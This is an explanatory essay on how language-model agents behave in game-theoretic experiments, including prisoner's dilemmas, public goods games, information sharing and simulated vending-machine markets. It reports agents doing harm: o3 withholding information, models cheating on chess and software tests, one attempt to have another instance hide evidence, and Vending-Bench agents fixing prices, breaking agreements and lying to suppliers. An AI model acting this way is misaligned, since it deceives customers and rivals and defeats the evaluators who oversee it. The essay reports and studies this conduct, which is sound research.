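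Single sentences in the prompt can have larger effects. In experiments by Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defected almost all the time when told "Maximize your own number of points", which an operator might also tell a purchasing agent. When told "Think about fair outcomes" instead, all five models adopted strategies close to Forgiver. Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to permanent retaliation when the researchers mentioned in the prompt that the game might end.

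A cooperation rate from a game therefore poorly predicts what a deployed agent will do, because the deployed agent has its own instructions and tools and may know a good deal about the other party. The effect of a change in conditions is more likely to carry over. For example, competitive instructions made most of the models defect more, and there is no obvious reason why this would stop in a procurement system. But the size of the effect could be very different there, so an operator would need to test its own agent with the instructions that agent will use.

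### Stakes and personas

Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) unchanged, so in theory it shouldn't affect how anyone plays. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 10,000 games of ten rounds each. Two instances of the same model played two suspects trying to keep their penalties low. Each got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other got 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

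All five models changed their behaviour as the payoffs were scaled, but in different ways. Grok 4.20 mostly defected when payoffs were tiny and cooperated up to 91% of the time when they were larger. GPT-5.4 Nano also became more cooperative as payoffs grew, with rates between 44% and 68%, while Qwen3 became slightly less cooperative. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 37% and 45%, with a dip at some of the fractional scales. Most of the change occurred at or below the original scale, so the models may have been reacting to unusual numbers like 0.06 more than to low stakes, and none of the games had real stakes.

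Averaged across the models, play that resembled constant defection became rarer as the payoffs grew. Han and colleagues also ran an evolutionary simulation, in which constant defection became more common because larger payoff differences strengthen selection. This contrast does not establish that higher stakes make AI agents more cooperative than evolution would. Grok and GPT accounted for most of the average decline, and the simulation describes strategies replacing one another, whereas the models stayed the same throughout.

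The researchers told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish, and Qwen3 and Grok did so at every scale. The cause is unknown. The story was about a criminal interrogation, so the models may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police, but that would not explain why Claude and Gemini behaved as expected at larger scales.

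The effect of scale also varied with the language of the prompt. This comparison is harder to interpret because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but included an instruction to maximise a reward.

In all five models, an agent's own previous move influenced its next move more than its partner's previous move did. Qwen3 was actually less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had defected. This is a more general problem for theories based on reciprocity, because retaliation does little to deter an agent that mostly repeats its own moves.

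### Delayed retaliation

Late retaliation is a weaker deterrent too. Suppose permanent retaliation starts d rounds after a defection, so the defector collects T for d rounds before its payoff drops to P. Cooperation then requires

δ^d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the standard payoffs, the lowest δ that supports cooperation rises from 0.5 when d is 1 to 0.87 when d is 5.

Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, studied cooperation between two agents in 60-second games. Each agent could change its move every second, but the change took a fixed time to take effect and reach the other agent. The agents ran on either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4. Their instructions described the delay and told them to maximise their own reward, but did not suggest exploiting the delay.

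Mutual cooperation was most common with no delay. It fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. In one game with a 5-second delay, an agent defected after deciding that its partner must be patient because the partner had not retaliated.

The formula above explains the fall but not the recovery. Nishimoto and colleagues think that long delays interrupt cycles of retaliation. Their agents tended to return to cooperating soon after a defection, and delayed retaliation set off fewer further defections. The researchers got a similar curve from a simple simulated player that usually copied its partner and, when it didn't, was more likely to defect the longer the delay.

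The short games may also have contributed to the recovery, since a 20-second delay leaves time for at most three changes to take effect one after another. Nishimoto and colleagues ran only ten games for each delay and gave all the agents the same very agreeable, careless and anxious personality. Less agreeable agents might not return to cooperation so quickly.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

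Some researchers have found that models cooperate less when they reason at length before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a one-round, four-player public goods game in which contributions were doubled. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by about 58%.

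They also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which are designed to work through a problem before answering. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

| Ordinary model → reasoning counterpart | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
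| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

These games had only one round, so defection was the best choice for a player that cared only about its own payoff. Perhaps o1 was just better at finding it. In one trial, GPT-4o included a reminder to "ensure self-interest" in the steps it set itself, which suggests that it understood the task as maximising its own payoff.

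Repeated games are a better test of whether reasoning does harm, because cooperating in them can raise a player's own earnings. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on. But the researchers had told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 did not know the game would be repeated and had less reason to give up points to keep its partners cooperating.

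*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6. Agents could also join an institution whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. The researchers counted an agent as a free-rider if it gave 5 tokens or fewer. The free-rider rate was 0% for all four ordinary models, 69% for o1-mini and 51% for o1-preview.

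The results for o3-mini, a later reasoning model, were less clear. Its share of free-riders was 7% at low reasoning effort, zero at medium and 30% at high. Yet its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. At high effort, about two-thirds of contributions were large and most of the rest were close to zero. Agents at high effort also punished each other more, and each earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

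Comparing o1 with GPT-4o can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because their training may differ in other ways. Varying the amount of reasoning within one model is more informative. Longer reasoning made GPT-4o much less cooperative and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly less, while o3-mini showed no steady trend. Affonso found little difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.5%) and its Thinking version (26.5%).

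More capable models sometimes cooperate more. In Affonso's games, Anthropic's most capable models cooperated about 70% of the time and its budget models about 40%. Reasoning may help a model work out that defection would score higher, but whether it then defects seems to depend on its training.

### When helping costs nothing

In a social dilemma, a model that doesn't cooperate may be responding to its payoffs. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ruled out that explanation by removing any penalty for helping. Ten instances of the same model worked for 20 rounds with instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. Each had tasks that required pieces of information held by the others. An agent that sent a piece lost nothing and kept its own copy.

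A simple program that always asked for what it needed and sent what others requested completed 204 tasks. Groups of o3 completed 17% as many, while groups of the less capable o3-mini completed 50%. The best-performing model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, at 79%.

A low score could mean that the agents were unwilling to share or that they couldn't organise the work. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When requests were automatic, the result depended mainly on whether agents shared. When sharing was automatic, it depended on whether they asked for the right information and submitted finished tasks. The table gives output as a percentage of the program's.

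| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Groups of o3 agents could do the work but often didn't share information. In 39% of its private reasoning notes, o3 explicitly planned to withhold information or use it as leverage. It called one piece "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and nothing to bargain for. Yadav and colleagues found no such plans in the notes of Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at organising the work.

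The reason for o3-mini's poor performance is less clear. Because its output was so low when requests were automatic, Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that withhold information. But it answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated. The many automatic requests may have changed its behaviour, in which case the test would overstate its unwillingness to share information.

Across the eight models, output had almost no correlation with general capability, as measured by user ratings (r = 0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. The experiment gives better evidence that a capable model can fail to cooperate, even when it gains nothing by doing so, than that capability makes no difference.

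The failures were also fairly easy to reduce. A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth as much as a completed task, nearly tripled o3's output. Without any bonus, its output rose by 83% when the researchers explicitly told it to request what it needed, send what others asked for, and submit each task as soon as it was ready. The original instructions had told o3 to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue, but did not say that this meant answering requests.

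## How does competition lead AI agents to cheat, lie or collude?

The o3 agents in the last experiment withheld information even though they had nothing to gain by it. In a market, an agent often gains by misleading a customer or a rival, and its operator may be pleased with the results. Developers can cause this behaviour by reinforcing whatever wins during training. An agent may also start cheating when it can't complete a task honestly, or when rivals in a market profit from its restraint.

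### An honest seller and an exaggerating one

Suppose firms A and B sell similar watch cases to the same 100 customers, and each uses an agent to write its advertisements. Each firm earns $10 per sale. If both agents describe the cases accurately, each firm sells 50. If only one agent exaggerates, its firm sells 70 and the honest firm sells 25, while five customers buy neither. If both exaggerate, neither product looks better and 20 customers buy neither, so each firm sells 40.

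| | B is honest | B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | $500, $500 | $250, $700 |
| A exaggerates | $700, $250 | $400, $400 |

Exaggerating earns A an extra $200 if B is honest and an extra $150 if B exaggerates. B has the same incentives, so both exaggerate and each earns $100 less than if both had been honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which being honest means cooperating. Unlike price-fixing, this cooperation also helps customers, who get the product they read about.

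If the firms compete every week, the threat of permanent retaliation can keep both honest when δ is at least (700 − 500)/(700 − 400), or 0.67. But B may not know what A's cases are made of, and if it recognises only half of A's false claims, the threshold rises to 0.8. Retaliation also harms customers, because it means more false advertising.

A fine deters exaggeration more directly. Once the expected fine exceeds $200 per round, honesty is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches one false advertisement in twenty, the fine has to exceed $4,000. The problem also disappears if customers can check the claims themselves, because exaggeration then wins no sales.

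### Training on what sells

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less truthful. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

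For each product, a model wrote two pitches, reasoning before each one. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personas, who commented on the pitches and chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The other two tasks worked the same way, with voters and social media users as the audiences.

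El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task. The simulated audience chose between the two models' messages, so a 50% win rate would be a tie. GPT-4o checked each message against its source for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results of training with text feedback.

| Task and model | Contests won by trained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
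|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also produced more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts. Of the ten combinations of model and problem, only Llama's disinformation on social media decreased.

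Some of these increases are tiny. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing reported in the paper's abstract is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23, which could easily be chance. The 6.3% sales gain reported alongside it came from the other training method. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from about 17 posts to 49, which is much harder to explain by chance.

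The simulated audience saw only the messages, so a false detail could win votes and had little chance of losing any. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. The second error is unlikely to have persuaded anyone, so some of the false claims may be a side effect of looser writing rather than attempts to persuade.

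Human participants also preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The training may also have made the pitches better written, so this doesn't show that the false claims persuaded participants. Qwen's sales pitches became misleading more often, even though it won barely more than half its contests.

The two pitches in each training comparison came from the same model, so the model never had to respond to a dishonest rival. A monopolist that trained its agent on customers' reactions would put the agent under much the same pressure. Competition matters because it gives firms a stronger reason to train agents this way and less time to check what else the agents learn.

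Reward hacking (also called specification gaming) is behaviour that scores well on the measure used to evaluate a model but that people don't want. El and Zou's measure, for example, counted customers' choices but not whether the claims made to them were true. Many developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open-source models and found that this training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%.

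All the models in that study also gamed their tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low, although the effect varied between tasks. Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models the lowest. Common fixes applied when running the models did not fully remove the behaviour.

### Cheating on hard tasks

A model may look for a way to cheat because honest work is failing. In 2025, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research told several models to beat a much stronger chess program. Some reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, tried to alter the file that recorded the board position instead of playing on.

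*Winning at All Cost* (2025) found similar behaviour in noughts and crosses. In one response, o3-mini planned to rewrite the board so that it already had two marks in a row. Another response proposed changing the code so that a full board counted as a win for the model. Some of these responses came from test conditions labelled "creative" and "evil", which presumably encouraged unusual solutions.

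More recent models cheat without such encouragement. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment as cheating. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer.

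GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made it almost impossible to say how capable the model was. METR usually reports a time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
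| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The gap between 11 and 270 hours also shows how much a developer could gain from cheating that evaluators miss. If customers choose between models by their test scores, a developer whose model solves the tasks honestly is in the same position as the honest watch-case seller.

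When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the longer tasks, so it must have flagged every attempt at them as cheating. This fits the idea that models cheat most when they are unlikely to succeed honestly. But longer tasks may also contain more bugs to exploit and leave more time to find them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to make the same task harder without changing its exploitable bugs. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task affect how often a model cheats.

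METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was open, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. If a later model showed much less of this behaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide it. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts to instruct another instance to hide evidence of misconduct. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

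### Competing vending machines

None of the models in METR's tests had a rival. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, studies what agents do when they have one. In its single-player test, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending business for a year, finding suppliers, setting prices and answering complaints. The agent's score is its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another.

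Inc. Russia describes a price agreement from the summer of 2026 between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents used human names and knew they were writing to other AI systems, but not which ones. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15, when a bottle cost them $1.50. After the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the new price the next day. Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement, although Sol had broken it first. The management accepted complaints in these games but never acted on them.

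Andon Labs described earlier and later rounds in several posts, including *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The table combines these with Inc. Russia's account and a Futurism report on the February round. Anthropic makes Opus and Fable, and xAI makes Grok.

| Round in 2026 | Price agreements | Deception and broken promises |
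|---|---|---|
| February: Opus 4.6 and others | Opus 4.6 formed a cartel, and bottled water rose to $3 | Opus 4.6 steered rivals towards expensive suppliers |
| May: Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models | No deceptive tactics found in Opus 4.8 |
| June: Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never did | Fable 5 planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies |
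| Summer: Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | All three took part, and Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi one |
| September: Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None | All three lied to suppliers, and Grok 4.7 also lied to rivals |

These results don't show a steady trend. Claude models became less collusive with Opus 4.8, became more collusive with Fable 5 and Opus 5, and stopped colluding with Opus 5.5. OpenAI's models became less honest with GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not paid for.

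The models' records also depend on their opponents. In the June games, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude but issued none, so it would probably have colluded less if it had played only against GPT-5.5. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also faced different rivals, but that can't fully explain the change between them, because Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

Each of the last three rounds had only four to six games. In a separate set of business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a difference that could still be due to chance. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and tried to coordinate more than twice as often per email.

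### Did rivals cause the lying, and did lying pay?

The most detailed examples of lying come from single-player runs, where there was no competing machine. In one, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. In another, it claimed to be already paying discounted prices that its supplier had refused to give, and the new supplier matched them. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so these were not memory errors.

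This kind of deception therefore doesn't require rival sellers, since an agent aiming for a high balance has a reason to mislead its suppliers even without them. Cartels and broken truces do require rivals, so the single-player version can't show them.

Dishonest agents did not always earn more. Fable 5 started all the cartels in its games and finished behind both opponents. GPT-6 Astra leads the single-player ranking with an average of $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. GPT-6 Sol did lie, and came second with $14,428, about 50% more than its predecessor. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but Andon Labs attributes the lower earnings to mistakes such as sending money to fraudulent wholesalers and leaving the machine mostly empty.

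So far, skill seems to affect earnings in these games more than honesty does, so operators that keep the highest-earning agents would not necessarily end up with dishonest ones. But a capable agent might earn even more by also lying, and comparing different models can't rule that out. Running the same model with and without a ban on lying would be a better test.

### Cooperating against customers

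Sol's broken agreement shows why a cartel is hard to sustain. Suppose customers want 90 bottles a day and always buy the cheapest. If three sellers all charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles at a profit of 65 cents a bottle and makes $19.50. If one of them cuts its price to $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60, which is $38.10 more that day.

If the others match the new price, each seller goes back to selling 30 bottles and makes $19.20 a day. The defector now makes 30 cents a day less than before its cut, and it would take 127 days to lose what it gained. It can also undercut the others again by another cent. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described being "squeezed by penny wars".

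A price war is a much stronger deterrent. If the other sellers respond by selling at cost, the defector loses $19.50 a day, which wipes out its gain within two days. Opus 4.8 joined an agreement and then raised its prices for core drinks by about 34%. When a rival cut its prices, Opus 4.8 tried to make the threat of a price war believable by warning that two of the sellers had "far deeper reserves" for one. Opus 5 added a reward, offering wholesale discounts only to competitors that kept their retail prices where it wanted them.

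Simpler programs can reach the same result without exchanging messages. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated markets in which each seller set prices using Q-learning, a method that tries different actions and learns which ones earn most in each situation. The situation here included the sellers' previous prices. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Nobody had programmed in this temporary punishment, which is of the kind that Fudenberg and Maskin analysed.

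High prices alone would be weaker evidence of collusion. A program may charge too much only because it stopped experimenting before it found that undercutting is profitable. Forcing a price cut helps distinguish collusion from this failure to learn, since only a colluding program has a reason to retaliate. According to *Institutional AI*, which also draws on later work by Klein, the stability of these high prices depends on timing and on what the programs can observe. This agrees with the earlier calculations, in which late or unreliable detection made cooperation harder.

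*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studied how sellers run by language models set prices. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, partly to avoid starting a price war. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the prompt substantially affected the prices.

Sellers can also collude by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment in which language-model firms with a lasting memory came to specialise in different products without communicating directly, and sets out to replicate it. In the Arena, Opus 5 tried to negotiate the same kind of division by product category. In another arrangement, which *Institutional AI* credits to Affonso, a shopping platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that complement each other and exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping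 agents, so customers can lose money without any agreement among the sellers.

Q-learning programs start with no concept of a cartel and need a very large number of rounds to learn to form one. A language model has already learned about price-fixing in training and can propose it in its first email, though its emails would give a competition authority a written record. It can also recognise that price-fixing is illegal and either refuse, as Opus 5.5 did, or carry on. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

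### From simulations to real markets

The instructions may explain some of the misconduct. One version of the Vending-Bench prompt told the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. Pal and colleagues found that much milder wording made several models defect in the prisoner's dilemma. But El and Zou told their models to stay truthful and still found more false claims after training. A company might also give its agent a sales target without mentioning honesty, so a test prompt focused only on profit could resemble real use.

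Models also often realise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying refunds because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Bluffing is normal in many games, and an agent that bluffs in one may behave well when real people could lose money. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson replied, according to Inc. Russia, that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models can.

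Fable 5's behaviour suggests that awareness of the simulation does not fully explain its misconduct. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers pushed it to, although the insurer would have been simulated, just like the customers. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided misconduct that is easy to detect and accepted misconduct that is harder to flag, such as quiet price coordination. If so, its refusals in a test would not reliably predict what it does when nobody is checking.

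The Arena also has no courts or regulators. A real company that fixes prices risks fines and lawsuits, and that risk might make honesty more profitable, as it did for the watch-case sellers. Some models respond to possible penalties. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules", but in another case it colluded after noting that nothing in the simulation prohibited it. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a different reason for refusing, writing that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains".

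An agent that behaves well only to avoid punishment will behave worse wherever enforcement is weak. The penalty also falls on the company, so it can deter the agent only if the company accounts for it in the agent's instructions or training. Andon Labs could test this by letting the Arena's management impose fines and varying how often it does so.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) rightly cautions that the results don't prove Opus 5 would act the same way in a live business. Evidence from real markets is stronger for pricing software than for language models, since the German petrol stations' margins rose after they adopted pricing software. Researchers can now study language-model agents in real businesses too. According to its *Safety Report August 2025*, Andon Labs had by then installed seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI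 and related companies. Agents chose the stock, suppliers and prices, and a false claim to a customer would cost someone real money.

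## Would copies of the same model cooperate with each other?

Only a few companies make leading models, so the purchasing agents of firms A and B may well be instances of the same model. Suppose they exchange notes only once, so neither can retaliate later. Each agent still does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if they are the same model, each has good reason to expect the other to make the same choice.

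The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought this was reason enough to cooperate. In a column first published in 1983, Hofstadter (1985) argued that rational players in the same position will reason the same way and reach the same answer. The only possible outcomes are then 3 each or 1 each, so a rational player should cooperate. He called such players superrational. He did not think one player's choice magically influences another's. *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him calling the idea "a statement of faith that reasoning is universal, at least among rational thinkers".

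Hofstadter tried the prisoner's dilemma on twenty acquaintances, with each playing against all the others for payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, but everyone would have earned $57 if all twenty had cooperated. Clever people evidently don't all reason alike. Two copies of a deterministic program will make the same choice if they receive identical inputs. Copies of a language model may not, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness.

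### The 5/7 threshold

Let p be the probability that B makes the same choice as A. If A cooperates, it expects pR + (1 − p)S. If it defects, it expects pP + (1 − p)T. Cooperating is better when

p > (T − S)/((T − S) + (R − P))

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 5/(5 + 2) = 5/7, or about 71%.

| Probability of the same choice | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
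|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 71% (5/7) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

This calculation follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the rest of the world. If A cooperates, it takes that as evidence that B is cooperating too.

A causal reasoner rejects the calculation because A's choice has no effect on B's. B cooperates with the same probability q whatever A does. A therefore expects 3q from cooperating and 1 + 4q from defecting, so defecting is always better by 1 + q. This holds even if the two agents are certain to match. The causal reasoner agrees that pairs of cooperating copies do better than pairs of defecting copies, but thinks A's choice only reveals which kind of pair A belongs to and can't change it.

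Philosophers have the same disagreement about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, yet people who take only the closed box usually leave richer. Fourny (2017) observes that taking both boxes fits the assumption behind Nash equilibrium that players choose independently. That assumption is much less natural for two programs that run the same code than for two people.

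The value of p is also hard to know. Suppose tests show that the two agents made the same choice in 94% of past exchanges. That would happen if each defected 97% of the time, independently of the other. B would then cooperate only 3% of the time even when A did, so A would expect 0.09 from cooperating and 1.12 from defecting. An evidential reasoner needs to know how much more often B cooperates when A cooperates than when A defects, which can't be worked out from the overall agreement rate alone.

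### Programs that read each other's code

Causal reasoners can also cooperate if each agent can read the other's code before choosing. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a version of the game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a simple example, IsMeBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two IsMeBots get 3 each. A player that submits any other program against IsMeBot gets at most 1, because IsMeBot defects. Even a causal reasoner would therefore submit IsMeBot against IsMeBot, because submitting a different program would cause the opponent to defect.

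IsMeBot's weakness is that any change to the code ends cooperation, even an added comment that doesn't affect what the program does. Instances of a language model would rarely pass such a test. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that exact copies would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. The two purchasing agents already have different prompts, since one names firm A as its client and the other names firm B.

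A more robust program looks at what the other program does rather than how it is written. Barasz and colleagues, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), studied cooperation based on mathematical proof. Their basic example, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, since each needs a proof about the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out why they cooperate:

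1. Let X be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If there is a proof of X, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes X true.
3. This follows from FairBot's code, so the proof system can prove the sentence "if X is provable, then X is true".
4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this sentence can also prove X itself.
5. A proof of X therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

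A player gains nothing by submitting a program that defects against FairBot. A sound proof system can't prove the false statement that this program cooperates, so FairBot finds no proof and defects too. Adding a comment to a program's code doesn't change the result, because the proof is about what the program does.

The original FairBot has unlimited time to search for a proof, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends the result to programs with limited computing time. But nobody knows how to prove that a language model, whose choices depend on billions of learned numbers, will cooperate. Firm B would also have to verify that the code it read was the code Firm A ran.

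Similarity-based cooperation requires much less information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues consider players that each submit a policy and learn only one number, which measures how different the two policies are. A typical policy cooperates if the difference is at most some threshold and defects otherwise. Suppose both firms submit the policy "cooperate if the difference is at most 0.1". The difference is zero, so both cooperate. If A instead submits a policy that always defects, and the difference rises to 0.5, B also defects.

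The method fails if A can change its final move without noticeably changing the number. A would then get 5 while B kept cooperating. Kundu and colleagues note that the 2022 paper takes the difference measure as given, so someone still has to build one for real agents.

### Same weights, different interests

Reading code and predicting choices matter only if the agents can gain from exploiting each other, and two copies may have nothing to gain. If both purchasing agents value the total payoff, each values mutual cooperation at 6, a single defection at 5 and mutual defection at 2. Each then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so they no longer face the dilemma.

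If each agent is trying to get the best deal for "my firm", identical weights do not remove the dilemma. Their goals are worded the same, but "my firm" means A to one agent and B to the other. The payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the shared weights only help each agent predict the other. The Claude agents that haggled with each other in Anthropic's Project Deal were in this position.

Many agents may fall in between, giving the other's payoff some weight w relative to their own. Cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3 + 3w and defecting on it is worth 5, so cooperation is better only if w is above 2/3. An agent with a weight of 1/2 would still exploit a cooperative copy. But it would cooperate with a copy that defected, because that would be worth 2.5 to it and mutual defection only 1.5.

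The part of a deployed agent's goal that refers to itself usually comes from the prompt, which names the person or firm it serves. Training can add goals that all instances share, whichever firm they work for. If the developer did not intend one of these goals, the copies face no dilemma in pursuing it together, and an operator can't rely on competition between them to keep them in check. But a shared goal does not guarantee good teamwork. The o3 agents, for example, withheld information from their own group.

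### Superorganisms

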